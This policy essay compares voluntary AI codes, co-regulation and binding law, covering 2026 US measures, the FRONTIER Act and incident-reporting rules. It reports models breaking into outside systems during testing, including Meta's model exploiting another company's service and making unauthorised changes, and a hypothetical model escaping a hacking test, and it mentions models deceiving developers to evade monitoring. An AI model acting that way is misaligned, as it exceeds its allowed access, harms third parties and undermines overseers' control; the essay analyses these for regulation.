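Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that regulators should start with persuasion and use harsher measures only if a company does not cooperate. They pictured the measures as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, then warnings and fines, and the loss of a licence at the top. Regulators spend most of their time on persuasion, but companies cooperate partly because they know they could lose their licence.

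Ayres and Braithwaite also described "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules and the state can punish violations. In their version, a regulator first approves the rules and can send weak ones back. California's SB 53 is similar, but it doesn't give the state the power to approve or reject a company's rules.

In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (2008), Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert studied voluntary environmental agreements in Europe's plastics and paper industries. They found that the threat of legislation was an important reason companies made commitments, and that pressure from campaigners also mattered.

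A calculation shows why the threat of regulation has to be credible. Suppose a law would cost a company $100 million, while a voluntary code would cost it $20 million and make the law less likely.

| Threat | Chance of a law without the code | Chance with the code | Expected cost without the code | Expected cost with the code | Does the company adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50% | 20% | $50m | $20m + $20m = $40m | Yes |
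| Weak | 10% | 4% | $10m | $20m + $4m = $24m | No |

The same figures support the opposite worry. Under the strong threat, the company adopts the code because doing so cuts the chance of a law by 30 percentage points. If the law would have protected people much better than the code, the public may be worse off.

In 1998, with the EU considering legislation, European carmakers promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. The average fell from about 186 grams in 1995 to about 154 in 2008, short of the target. The EU then passed a binding limit of 130 grams for 2015, which carmakers reached two years early. The voluntary agreement produced some progress but probably delayed the stronger rule by several years.

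The binding rule was less successful than the official figures suggest. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that cars' emissions were about 9% higher on the road than in laboratory tests in 2001, and about 40% higher in the mid-2010s. Carmakers had become better at passing the test. AI regulators could have the same problem if they set a legal limit on a score that developers can train for.

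### The United States in 2026

The past year offers a rough test of both theories, although too much happened at once to isolate the effect of any one threat.

#### A voluntary framework with force behind it

Trump's executive order of 2 June asked companies for early access to their models but disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these measures together work like a licensing system.

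Leading developers agreed to a review framework at the White House in early August (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). They may have agreed partly because they had seen what the government could do to Anthropic, a motive Ayres and Braithwaite would predict.

But their pyramid works best when companies know what will move them up or down. The administration decided not to publish the framework, and a source told Nolan that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", two terms that help determine which models it covers. The framework also appears to leave out models whose weights anyone can download. A developer that wants to avoid Anthropic's experience may learn to please officials without finding out which safety practices they expect.

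Few people outside the administration have defended the secrecy. In September, 28 groups ranging from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen asked Trump to publish the framework. In their letter, released by ARI (2026), they accept that some details may need to stay secret, but warn that a framework known only to the largest companies could give those companies an advantage over smaller competitors. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

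#### The FRONTIER Act

The bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July would put much of this on a public legal basis. Its duties increase with a developer's size:

- Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
- Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, with more than $50 million in revenue, would also have to follow a published framework and hire an auditor each year to check that they did.
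- Those with $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also need a licensed inspector to judge at least twice a year whether the framework was good enough.

The last duty addresses the main weakness of SB 53, which is that a company can comply fully with a poor framework. Fines could reach $1 million for each day a violation continued, so a company that reported an incident 30 days late could owe $30 million. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model's release, development or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

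An earlier, weaker draft relied on private audits and gave no federal agency a veto over releases, as the privacy association IAPP noted. It would also have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a statement on Capitol Releases, Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the July version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". That version went to committee on 23 July and was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

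#### Blocked bills and an accord on the same day

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have given AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

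Two senators tried to pass AI legislation by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. On 16 September, Republican John Kennedy asked the Senate to pass a bill requiring a "kill switch" in advanced models. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected that Congress should understand the technology first and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in software that analyses prescriptions. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul proposed a bipartisan study committee instead, and that Kennedy rejected it as another delay.

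On 29 September, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked an AI safety bill from the Democrat Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Cruz's own talks with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had also stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The six companies signed the White House accord on the same day that Cruz blocked Warner's bill.

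Congress therefore posed little threat when the companies signed. If a threat led them to sign, it more likely came from the White House, which had already used export controls, or from public anger over the summer's hacking incidents. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment fits the theory better, since no federal law seemed close to passing in February. But one company's decision is weak evidence, and Anthropic gave competition as its reason.

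There is also little sign so far that the accord delayed legislation. The Senate talks stalled before anyone signed it, and Paul objected to the kill switch bill on other grounds. Since then the bills have become stronger. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three that were on the table by 4 December:

| Bill | Main approach | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, federal safety standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |
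| MONITOR Act | A licence before each advanced model's release | Relies on private organisations for evaluations |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification, and federal power to block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, because Obernolte has not formally signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act. The next Congress will be a better test of whether legislators treat the accord as a basis for legislation or as a reason not to legislate, especially if the companies meet their first deadlines.

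#### Legislators who asked for both

On 3 September the lead sponsors of the frontier AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois asked AI companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development that outsiders could verify. Their reason was that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, but they said the framework should not replace state, federal or international action (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*).

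The statement is good evidence that people can support voluntary measures without opposing law. But five legislators cannot protect companies from antitrust suits by asking them to cooperate.

### Example: a model breaks into another company

By August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during testing. Nolan reports that a contractor's configuration error gave Meta's model internet access, and that the model exploited a flaw in another company's service and made unauthorised changes.

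Suppose something similar happens on Monday 1 March 2027. An unreleased model, trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, escapes a hacking test and alters files at a small software company. It causes $200,000 in damage and injures nobody. The developer, which signed both the White House accord and the EU code, discovers the break-in on Wednesday 3 March.

| Rule | Who must be told | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
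|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nobody outside the company | None | None |
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services, if the incident qualifies | 18 March (15 days) | $1 million per violation |
| EU code and AI Act | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 8 March (5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach) | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

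Under the accord, auditors or the people running the controls should eventually tell the board's safety committee about the break-in. But the accord sets no deadline for reporting it. It also has no penalties for missing the dates it does set (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

The developer might not report the incident to California either. SB 53 requires a report when loss of control over a model causes death or injury, or when an incident causes catastrophic harm, and this incident did neither. The law also requires a report if the model deceived its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But the developer is the first to judge whether that happened, and it has an obvious interest in deciding that the model exploited a configuration error without deceiving anyone. If someone's life were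 in immediate danger, the developer would have to report within 24 hours.

New York's law would shorten the normal deadline to 72 hours, but that does not help if the incident falls outside the definition. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have closed this gap because it counts any loss of control as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt.

The EU rules are the most demanding, but the developer could dispute whether they apply. The code covers serious incidents throughout a model's life, including cyberattacks. But the AI Act's duties mostly begin when a company puts a model on the EU market, and this model was still in testing. Kwon and Casper found that the Act probably covers some internal use but exempts systems built solely for scientific research. A cautious company would report by 8 March, even if it planned to dispute later whether the rules applied.

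None of these three sets of rules clearly requires the developer to tell the company whose files its model changed. Other laws might, and the company could sue if it found out. A sensible amendment would require developers to notify affected companies within a day or two, since these companies may need to repair their systems before regulators finish reading the report.

### The main positions

The Trump administration comes closest to arguing that voluntary rules are enough. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that Trump still opposed regulation. Supporters of this approach say that rigid rules could hold back useful AI and that nobody yet knows which rules work. The second point is fair, but the administration has weakened its case by using export controls to force a company to withdraw its models. Adam Thierer of the R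 Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" that could be more burdensome than President Biden's approach.

Others want industry to write most of the rules and the state to enforce them. Scott Wiener's SB 53 is the clearest example. OpenAI's June proposal for a federal law would also build on company frameworks, adding annual outside audits and a compulsory evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. But CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that OpenAI's plan could override state laws before the federal system has the methods and auditors it needs.

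ARI thinks binding law must come first, and Alex Pascal, the Harvard critic of the White House accord, also wants regulation. Anthropic has moved some way towards this position. In June it proposed a testing system that would work more like aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Senator Bernie Sanders goes further and wants to ban superintelligence, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

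These positions partly reflect different views of the danger. People who expect mostly small, repairable harms can accept letting companies experiment and correct mistakes later, but those who think one release could cause a pandemic need a way to prevent that release, which no pledge or fine can guarantee.

### When each tool makes sense

Guidelines suit questions that researchers are still working out, such as how to measure whether a model is hiding its abilities. Writing an unproven measure into law could commit everyone to a bad test. Guidelines are also enough when following them benefits the company anyway, as with protecting its model weights from competitors.

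A public pledge is useful when companies need to act within weeks and outsiders can see whether they did. It is a poor choice when a company would lose its lead by keeping the promise and face almost no consequences for breaking it.

Co-regulation works better once experts trust the available tests but some companies skip them. The state needs enough staff to review industry frameworks, the power to reject weak ones, and a penalty larger than what a company gains by ignoring an approved framework. It should also set a date after which its own rules apply if industry has not finished writing the standards, so that companies cannot postpone the law by working slowly.

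Detailed binding rules make most sense when the harm would fall mainly on outsiders, could not be undone, and could come from a company that would never adopt voluntary measures. Mandatory reporting of break-ins is a good early candidate, because regulators can require a report within 72 hours without first solving the science of AI safety.

A government also needs an emergency power to stop a model if it poses a danger that nobody foresaw. That power should come with published criteria, written reasons and quick access to a court. Anthropic's models were available again within three weeks, but the next company to receive such an order should be able to find out what it has to fix.
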